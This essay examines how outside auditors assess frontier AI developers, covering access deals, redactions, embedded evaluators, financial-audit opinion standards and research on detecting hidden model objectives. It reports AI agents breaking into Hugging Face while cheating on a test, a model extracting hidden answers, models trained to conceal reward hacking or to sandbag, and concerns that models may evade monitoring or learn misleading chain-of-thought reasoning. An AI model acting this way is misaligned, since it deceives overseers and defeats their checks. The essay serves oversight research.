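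METR could also disagree with more authority because it had seen more. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on AI that automates AI research, and METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR faulted the sample size and framing of a staff survey. The section relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR knew some of this evidence from other work with the company, and that METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

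For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how well the companies control their AI agents. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any of that evidence, but the companies had no editorial control over the report.

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviews with researchers and a private version of the company's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from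 the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This would have been much harder to see from the public report alone.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had seen this evidence, so the redactions kept it from the public rather than from METR. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

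Investigating incidents requires a different kind of access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. METR's *Featured Research* lists the August 2026 result as a "brief" investigation of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, for incidents in general, METR wants to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior.

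Government testers have also depended on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws and at first considered them useless to an attacker. A tester with less time might have stopped there, but CAISI analyzed the flaws further, combined them with another technique, and could then take over a user's session about half the time.

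### The reasons for holding back

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a fair argument against publishing the details. But an auditor can see a trade secret without publishing it, so the argument justifies withholding the details from an auditor only if the auditor is likely to leak them.

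Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers fear evaluators working inside a company could take its secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where a small "clean team" reads the other side's confidential files and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an audit, two people might read the reward signals on site and tell their colleagues only what they concluded. The lead auditor would then sign off on conclusions based on evidence that the rest of the team never saw. The measures that Reuters describes would have greater drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to admit that the company rushed a safety test if a colleague is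 in the room. A ban on working at two companies would shrink an already small pool of auditors, since METR alone has tested models from at least four companies.

**Theft of weights** is a more serious worry. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Auditors can be vulnerable too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

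An auditor seldom needs a copy of the weights, because it can test the model on the developer's machines. But the developer may then be able to watch the tests and learn how to pass them. Secure enclaves, isolated areas of hardware that protect each side's material from the other, could prevent this. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

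**Privacy** is the usual objection to showing auditors customer conversations and some training data, and the law may restrict access to them. The auditor can instead use supervised queries, writing a question that the developer runs on the data and getting back a count or a summary. This way, an auditor might learn how many users asked about a particular toxin without reading anyone's messages. But the auditor has to trust that the developer searched all the data, and can't come across a problem by chance that nobody thought to ask about. Samples with names removed help a little if the auditor picks them.

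Some files are hazardous in themselves, such as test results on pathogens or a detailed account of how to get past a filter. A few specialists can read them under tight security, but the lead auditor may not know enough biology to question what the specialists report. Export controls can shrink the team further by keeping some information from foreign nationals.

**Cost** is a weak reason for the largest developers to limit an audit. Even the smallest company required to have an audit could probably pay for one at AAL-2 with well under 1% of its revenue. Staff time may be a bigger problem, since the engineers who can explain a training run are often busy with the next one. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors more commonly rerun only results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a danger threshold. This saves a lot of work, but assessors will probably miss a result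 that is badly wrong but looks comfortably safe.

Qualified auditors are scarce, and a developer can't fix the shortage alone. In 2025, the Forum counted few organizations able to do rigorous and secure assessments. Specialist subcontractors and more funding would help. METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026. It takes no payment for its assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models. Large consultancies could supply staff faster, but they often have other business with the companies they would examine.

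### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator working inside the company can follow up a chance remark or ask for a file that no outsider knew existed, so embedding partly addresses most of the problems above.

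Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication in their negotiations as of October 5, but that Anthropic had become less strict with some evaluators by October 8. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety and wants evaluators to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged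 information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. This access goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, where an auditor can examine anything.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. A customer who hears that Anthropic has outside evaluators should therefore ask which tier those evaluators are in.

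Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Illinois act forbids a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but doesn't define the term, so a regulator may have to decide whether a partnership like this one counts.

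OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The newsletter writer thezvi welcomes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. Evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had asked to analyze internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR proposed. None of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which will be an Illinois auditor's main duty from 2028.

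Apollo's terms for interviews are unusual. Apollo can't publish a claim based on an employee's account unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Outside readers would then know that an employee's account is missing from the evidence, though not what the employee said.

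Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three of them for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

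The Illinois act may not reassure employees whom auditors want to interview. It forbids developers to punish safety staff for reporting dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate, but the list does not include outside auditors. Other laws may protect an employee who answers an auditor's questions, but an auditor who wants frank interviews should get the developer to promise in the contract not to retaliate.

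## Working out what an exclusion does to the audit's conclusion

An auditor who can't get frank interviews, or who never sees an important file, still has to sign a report. A gap like this may have no effect on the conclusion or may undermine almost all of it, and the gap's size is a poor guide to how much it matters. An auditor can use the following procedure before signing, and a reader can apply it to a finished report.

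1. Write the conclusion as a precise claim that could turn out to be false.
2. List everything that has to be true for the claim to be true.
3. Mark the items that nobody examined.
4. Ask how wrong the claim could be if those items were bad.
5. Choose the form of the conclusion: unqualified (a clean opinion), qualified, a disclaimer of opinion, or a narrower claim.

Financial auditors have strict rules for the last step, and AI auditors can adopt most of them. Financial auditing will be less help with the first four steps, because company accounts come in standard categories and a developer's safety work does not.

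### Writing the claim and listing what it depends on

Pellworth is an invented developer, and its figures are invented too. Its auditor might begin with "Pellworth's safeguards work", which nobody could show to be false. It would be better to define "harmful" and write "From January to June 2029, Pellworth's model answered fewer than 2% of the harmful requests it received".

Developers sometimes do this already. In a 2025 report that METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". It explained what it meant by sabotage and specified which future models the assessment would also cover. Such limits are easy to overlook. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and METR's own review of it, made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Neither document covered Claude Mythos Preview,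 so a customer who applied the conclusion to that model had no support for it.

Pellworth's claim depends on how the model responds in three channels: a consumer app, an interface that businesses connect their own software to, and internal agents, which are copies of the model that work inside the company. Harmful requests can reach these agents from a rogue employee or from instructions hidden in a web page. The claim also depends on how the requests divide among the channels, whether the test questions resemble real ones, and whether the tested version is the one in use. It does not depend on who can steal the weights, so weight security stays off the list, even if it matters for other reasons.

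METR published a list like this when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It concluded that further development over the next six months was unlikely to produce AI that could speed up AI research tenfold or survive on its own outside human control. METR's table lists the five assumptions behind this conclusion and what OpenAI had told METR about each. For instance, OpenAI asserted that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR states that it assumed these assertions were true without verifying them. It also names risks it did not assess, such as misuse, and explains that it left out sabotage of the developer's own work partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with OpenAI.

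A developer's unverified assertions have some value. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" raised METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results. But such assertions are weaker than evidence the auditor has seen, so it is best to mark each item as examined, taken on the developer's word, or not examined.

The list remains useful after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want findings to come with explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. If Pellworth's auditor lists "the tested version is the one in use", a customer knows to ask again after the next update.

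### How far off the claim could be

Suppose 70% of the harmful requests come through Pellworth's app, 25% through the business interface and 5% through the internal agents. The auditor tests only the app and finds that the model answers 0.5% of harmful requests there. The app contributes 0.70 × 0.5% = 0.35% to the overall rate at which the model answers harmful requests. In the other two channels, the model might refuse all of them or answer all of them, so the overall rate is between 0.35% and 30.35%.

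The auditor then tests the business interface and finds that the model answers 2% there. This adds 0.25 × 2% = 0.5%, and only the agents remain unknown.

| Channels tested | Known contribution | Untested share of requests | Possible overall rate | The 2% claim fails if the untested channels answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 0.35% | 30% | 0.35% to 30.35% | 5.5% or more |
| App and business interface | 0.85% | 5% | 0.85% to 5.85% | 23% or more |

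The last column is often more useful than the worst case, because a channel is unlikely to answer every harmful request. An auditor can ask an engineer whether the figure is plausible. A rate of 23% would be surprising if the agents run behind the same filters as the app, but quite possible if they run without any.

If Pellworth's auditor had skipped this analysis and assumed that the untested channels behaved like the tested one, it would have reported an overall rate of 0.5%, even though the business interface turned out to have four times the app's rate.

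The range rests on assumptions. The 70%, 25% and 5% shares probably came from Pellworth, and if the agents really receive 15% of the requests, the upper limit is much too low. The shares can also change, since people whom the app refuses may try the business interface. The measured rates are uncertain too. Five answers in 1,000 test requests would give 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The arithmetic also counts every answered request equally, although one answer from an agent with access to company systems might do more damage than a hundred in the app.

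In a real evaluation, the range can be so wide that the measurement is nearly useless. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them.

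METR had faced the same question with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but that model's estimate moved only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which did not affect METR's conclusions. A gap that is harmless for one model may therefore matter for another, so an auditor has to redo the fourth step for each model.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR declined to treat any of its three figures as robust. It concluded only that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. Making a weaker claim was sensible, though part of the evidence for it came from the company under review.

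### Choosing the form of the conclusion

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for use in many countries. Under its standard ISA 705, *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, auditors who can't get enough evidence have to decide whether the errors they might have missed could be material and, if so, whether the effects could also be pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific parts of the accounts, if they are confined to one part that makes up a substantial proportion of the whole, or if they concern a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding the accounts.

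Possible effects that are material but not pervasive lead to a qualified opinion, in which the auditor approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the gap. If the effects could be both, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, which means declining to express any opinion. (There is also an adverse opinion, for accounts that the auditor knows to be badly wrong. A gap alone can't justify one, because the auditor doesn't know what is in it.)

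Two of the standard's model reports show how much the answer to the second question affects the auditor's conclusion. In both, the auditor is denied access to the finances of a company in which the client has invested. The auditor qualifies the opinion in one report, where the possible effects are material but limited, and disclaims an opinion in the other, where the investment makes up over 90% of the client's net assets.

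The American rules are similar. *AS 3105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of listed companies, bases the choice on the nature and size of the possible effects and on how many items they involve. For other American audits, *AU-C 705 Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* defines "pervasive" the same way as the international standard. Britain has its own edition of the international standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 705* (2025).

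Pellworth's auditor could use these four forms:

| Form | When it fits | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | No gap could change a reader's decision | "The model answered fewer than 2% of harmful requests." |
| Qualified | A gap could change a decision, but its possible effects are limited | "Except for the possible effects of failures in the internal agents, which we could not test, the model answered fewer than 2% of harmful requests." |
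| Disclaimer | The possible effects are too large or widespread for any overall view | "We could test only the consumer app and express no opinion on the overall rate." |
| Narrower claim | The audit set out to answer a smaller question, and the auditor had all the evidence for it | "In the consumer app, the model answered fewer than 2% of harmful requests. We did not examine other channels." |

If only the app is tested, a disclaimer on the overall rate seems right, because the untested channels could easily push that rate past 2%. The choice is harder if two channels are tested, because the agents receive only 5% of the requests but in the worst case would account for about 85% of the harmful answers. An auditor could reasonably qualify the opinion given evidence that the agents share the app's filters, but should probably disclaim if the agents are known to run unfiltered. ISA 705 leaves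 this to the auditor's judgment, and two competent auditors might disagree.

The exact wording of the exception matters. The IAASB and the PCAOB reject "subject to" as too weak and require "except for" or something equally direct. The PCAOB also forbids an auditor to write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception has to concern what might be wrong in the accounts. A reader of an AI audit would likewise learn little about what might be wrong from "except for our lack of access to the agents". It would be clearer to write "except for any failures in the agents".

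A narrower claim is honest only if the auditor doesn't use it to rescue a failed audit. Under AS 3105, an auditor can agree to examine only the balance sheet, and this doesn't count as a scope limitation if nobody restricts access to the information behind it. But under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, since a reader could mistake it for approval of the rest. By the same reasoning, an auditor in Illinois couldn't assess something narrower than compliance with Section 10 and call it the statutory audit.

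### When management imposes the limit

Suppose Pellworth agrees to an audit of all three channels and then, in the second month, blocks access to the agents. The IAASB requires a financial auditor in this position to ask management to remove the limit. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the board, or whoever else oversees management, and look for other ways to get the evidence. Telling the board could restore access, because the refusal may have come from a research manager whom the directors would overrule.

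If none of this works and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors already found that would have changed the opinion, and may also have to inform regulators or the owners. An auditor who has nearly finished can instead complete what is possible, issue a disclaimer that explains the limit, and then withdraw. In an AI audit, this would usually be better for the public, because a quiet withdrawal leaves no report.

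The PCAOB is blunter. When the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

A client can also propose the limit before the work begins. Of these rules, the closest to an AI audit is ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for examining matters other than past financial results. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who expects the proposed limit to lead to a disclaimer must turn the job down, unless the law requires them to accept it. The Illinois act doesn't seem to force any particular firm to take the work, so a firm that follows this standard would have to refuse such a contract.

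ISAE 3000 also covers cases where a client wants to narrow the audit partway through. The auditor may agree only if there is a reasonable justification, and can't disregard evidence gathered before the change. If Pellworth proposes to drop the business interface a week after the auditor finds bad results there, the auditor must still take those results into account.

The standard also applies when a law prescribes the report's wording, as the Illinois act does with "substantially complied". The auditor must consider whether readers might misunderstand the words and whether an added explanation would help. If no explanation would help, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it. An auditor who does the work because the law requires it can't claim that the audit followed the standard. An Illinois auditor who left out a channel could therefore keep the statutory phrase and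 explain the gap beside it.

### Faults that an audit can miss

Some exclusions concern a fault that is either there or not, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. For these, it is useful to ask how likely the fault is after a clean audit. If 20 of 1,000 developers like Pellworth have the fault, the chance of a fault before anyone looks, called the prior, is 2%.

If an audit catches 80% of faults and never raises a false alarm, it finds 16 of the 20 developers with the fault and misses 4. Those 4 get clean reports, as do the 980 developers without it, so a developer with a clean report has a 4 in 984 chance of having the fault, or about 0.4%. An audit that catches only 20% misses 16, which raises that chance to about 1.6%. That is only slightly below the 2% a reader would have assumed with no audit, yet both auditors could write "we found no hidden triggers".

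Excluding the training records, for instance, might turn the first kind of audit into the second. The auditor still tests for triggers, so the component doesn't look excluded, but the test catches far less. An exclusion statement should therefore cover missing detection methods as well as missing components.

False alarms change the result for a clean report very little. If the audit wrongly flags 10% of sound developers, the 0.4% rises to about 0.45%. But it would then flag 98 sound developers along with the 16 faulty ones, so most of the alarms would be wrong.

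The calculation depends most on the catch rate, and real catch rates are disputed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted version, and its main disagreement with the company was about how reliably the alignment tests would reveal a problem.

The catch rate can also fall as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. It adds that ordinary pre-release tests can't check for such evasion, and that doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems. So a run of clean results without that access is weaker evidence than it looks.

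Priors are even harder to settle. An insurer can count house fires, but there are only a few frontier developers, and none has yet had a mandatory audit. Any count would also miss faults that no auditor can detect. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so experience goes out of date quickly. One expert might take the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that serious faults are common, while another might treat it as a failure of one test environment.

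This disagreement matters because, with a prior of 20%, the stronger audit leaves a nearly 5% risk of a fault and the weaker one about 17%. Auditors would do better to report their catch rate, with the evidence for it, than to publish a single probability of a fault, because readers could then start from their own priors.

### Exclusion as evidence

An exclusion can itself be evidence of a fault, which the example so far has not taken into account. Developers often help choose what the auditor leaves out, and some have a reason to hide a fault. Suppose developers with the fault exclude the relevant component 60% of the time, while the others exclude it 20% of the time, perhaps to save money or protect trade secrets. Of the 1,000 developers, 12 of the 20 with the fault exclude the component, as do 196 of the 980 without it. A developer that excludes the component therefore has a 12 in 208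 chance of having the fault, or about 5.8%.

That is nearly three times the original 2%, before any testing. Still, 94% of the developers that exclude the component are sound, so an exclusion is a reason to ask questions but weak grounds for an accusation. The 792 developers that include the component have a risk of about 1%, which falls to about 0.2% for those that pass the audit that catches 80% of faults.

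The result depends on the gap between the two exclusion rates, 60% and 20%, which nobody has measured. If faulty and sound developers exclude the component equally often, the exclusion carries no information about whether there is a fault. The rates would be roughly equal for a fault the developer doesn't know about, unless the carelessness that caused it also makes the company reluctant to admit auditors. They are certainly equal when the law excludes the component for every developer. A reader should therefore find out who asked for the exclusion before treating it as a warning.

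Financial auditors accept the basic idea, though they don't quantify it. The IAASB notes that a limit imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk and whether the auditor should continue the audit. Likewise, if a developer refuses an AI auditor access to one set of logs, the auditor might test the neighboring ones more thoroughly.

Companies can also opt out of an assessment entirely. A comment posted with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) points to a footnote acknowledging that participating companies could leave silently at any time. If so, outsiders couldn't know whether any company had left besides the four that stayed. METR calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

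If customers start to punish exclusions, sound developers will have more reason to open everything they can to the auditor. Developers that still refuse will look more suspicious, perhaps rightly. But a developer with a fault may learn to let the auditor in and hide the fault better, so audits would catch a smaller share of faults.

### When an exclusion is harmless

An exclusion doesn't weaken a conclusion that would hold whatever the excluded part showed. If Pellworth claimed only that its model answered fewer than 6% of harmful requests, its auditor could skip the agents, because even in the worst case the rate is 5.85%. That margin is thin, and it relies on Pellworth's figures for the traffic. Several exclusions need to be checked together, because their combined effect could exceed the margin even if each one alone would not.

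However, the reader may care about a different conclusion from the one the audit reached. Excluding the training data may not affect a finding that Pellworth kept its own promises, but a hospital still can't tell from the audit whether the model learned from unreliable medical texts. The hospital should write down the claim it cares about and run the procedure on that.

An auditor can also make up for a gap by getting the evidence another way. A financial auditor who couldn't watch the client count its stock might satisfy themselves about the quantities through other procedures. According to the PCAOB's *AI 23* (the letters stand for "auditing interpretation"), the audit then has no significant limitation, and the report need not mention one. Pellworth's auditor could similarly sample the agents' logs, as long as Pellworth didn't pick the sample.

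Sometimes another examination covers what the audit excluded. Gomez and colleagues describe security certificates that developers already obtain from outsiders, and propose internal audit departments that would report to the board and have wide access to company information. Pellworth's auditor could rely on such work after checking that it answers the same question, covers the same model or system, and is recent enough. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date quickly and findings about governance to last longer. A review of who can halt a release may still be good evidence after a year, but a test of a filter probably won't be.

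The auditor also has to read the other report's exclusions, including any suppliers it carved out. Otherwise Pellworth's auditor might skip the agents on the assumption that a security firm had reviewed them, when the firm had left them out because it expected Pellworth's auditor would cover them.

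## What is missed when the training process is left out

When Pellworth's auditor skipped the internal agents, it could still calculate an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, because the agents received only 5% of the requests. An auditor that leaves out training can't calculate such a limit. The same training produced the model in all three channels, so a fault from training could appear in any of them, or only in a situation that nobody thought to test.

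Many claims about a model hold up even if the auditor doesn't examine how it was trained. If an auditor sends the app 10,000 typical harmful requests and the model answers 50, it answers about 0.5% of such requests, whatever the training data contained. But this assumes that the model responds to test requests as it would to real ones and that the developer didn't train it on the test. An auditor who has only the finished model can partly check these assumptions, but not fully.

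### The 2024 argument for more access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction, so an audit's result depends on which ones the auditor guesses are worth trying. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models could mostly just send prompts, read the answers and look at a few summary documents. Such testing can reveal a fault but can't prove that none exists. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

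Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers how the developer built the model, including its training data, code, methods and internal test results. An auditor with only the weights can't evaluate the data or the methods. Knowing how the model was built can also suggest what to test. If an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training data, for example, the auditor could look for that group's biases in the model. Casper and colleagues also cited researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found child abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked.

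*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) repeats part of this argument, that sampling answers can't cover the possible inputs efficiently. But Casper and colleagues drew on many separate studies of individual techniques. A more direct test would give several teams different access to the same flawed model.

### A model with a concealed goal

Marks and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking), then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that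 a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts and read answers through an API did not.

This is the most direct evidence for showing auditors the training process, but it is weak. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that the model in the exercise was certain to have something wrong with it. A real auditor doesn't know that, and may report a problem in a sound model.

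The researchers had also planted the goal on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behavior added by narrow extra training may be easier to find than behavior that emerges gradually in ordinary training. The exercise therefore shows that a model can hide a goal from a team that only questions it, and that a team with more access can find such a goal, but not how often either would happen at a real developer.

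People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers later replaced them with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with tools for chat, data analysis and reading the model's internals solved the same exercise 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%, so good tools are not enough by themselves.

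### Results from many models

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 altered versions of an open model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests, and most had been trained not to confess. An AI investigator, running on one of Anthropic's smaller models, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue. That tool doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require more access than a chat window gives.

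Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the strictest training against confession. This weakens the part of the 2024 argument about white-box access, at least for current tools, but doesn't refute it, because whether such access helps depends on the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that questioning alone wasn't enough in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where models deliberately underperformed in tests.

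Goyal and colleagues found something similar when they trained small programs to detect lies by four language models. They scored each detector by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from honest answers. A detector trained on 100 conversations and one layer of the model's internal activity scored 0.92, slightly better than one trained on 3,000 conversations without internal activity. But even detectors with full internal access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on average when tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on.

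None of AuditBench's tools gave the investigator the training data, but their success still depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from sample conversations and had been trained more strictly not to confess it. An auditor who doesn't know how a developer trained its model doesn't know which catch rate applies, and the chance that the model still has a fault after a clean audit depends heavily on that rate.

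In one case the investigator learned about the training data indirectly. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this. When a tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An auditor with access to the training data could have searched it directly.

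Egler and colleagues tested access to training data more directly. Developers let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and a few customers might use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. The researchers prepared eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, then had an AI auditor examine each one 20 times per set of tools.

| What the AI auditor could use | Harmful fine-tunes caught at a 5% false alarm rate | AUROC |
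|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions and the training data | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Questions, the training data and a harm test adapted to it | 57.6% | 0.865 |

Questioning a model was barely better than guessing, because some of the harmful models misbehaved only under conditions they had learned from the training data. An auditor who had read the data could work out those conditions and test for them. This supports the 2024 argument for outside-the-box access much better than AuditBench supports the argument for white-box access.

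The percentages are uncertain because each false alarm rate is based on 100 audits of the harmless fine-tunes. At a 1% rate, which allows a single false alarm, the auditor with every tool caught 56.2% of the harmful ones, but only 4.2% when it couldn't run code. The task was also easier than auditing a developer's whole training process, because the datasets were small enough for an AI to summarize in full and the auditor could assume that the original model was harmless.

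### When the reward spoils the evidence

Behavior in tests is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. One remedy is to check the reasoning a model writes before it answers, called its "chain of thought" (CoT), for signs that it has noticed the test. METR used an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to help judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

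Auditors can rely on a model's reasoning only if it is honest. During reinforcement learning, automated graders score the model's attempts at a task, and the scores determine the reward. If the graders can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever reasoning earns a good score, even if it is misleading, as OpenAI explains in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*.

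This has happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticized Anthropic and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, citing how frankly OpenAI's o3 model described its intent to misbehave. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning during parts of several newer models' training. Redwood may still be right about o3, but these well-informed outsiders had read a model's reasoning and drawn a conclusion about OpenAI's training that was too generous.

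Testing the finished models would probably not have revealed the mistake. OpenAI's own measure of how well a monitor can use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI found no clear harm but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of his added worry. He estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training taught the models to stop mentioning concerning things such as power-seeking goals.

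To do better, he would need to know how much training took place. He guesses that training GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens (pieces of words). The affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts, and OpenAI's comparisons couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of those scores. On these figures, up to 1.5 billion tokens could have trained the model in the wrong direction, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI knows the real number but considers it commercially sensitive, though a statutory auditor could see it in confidence.

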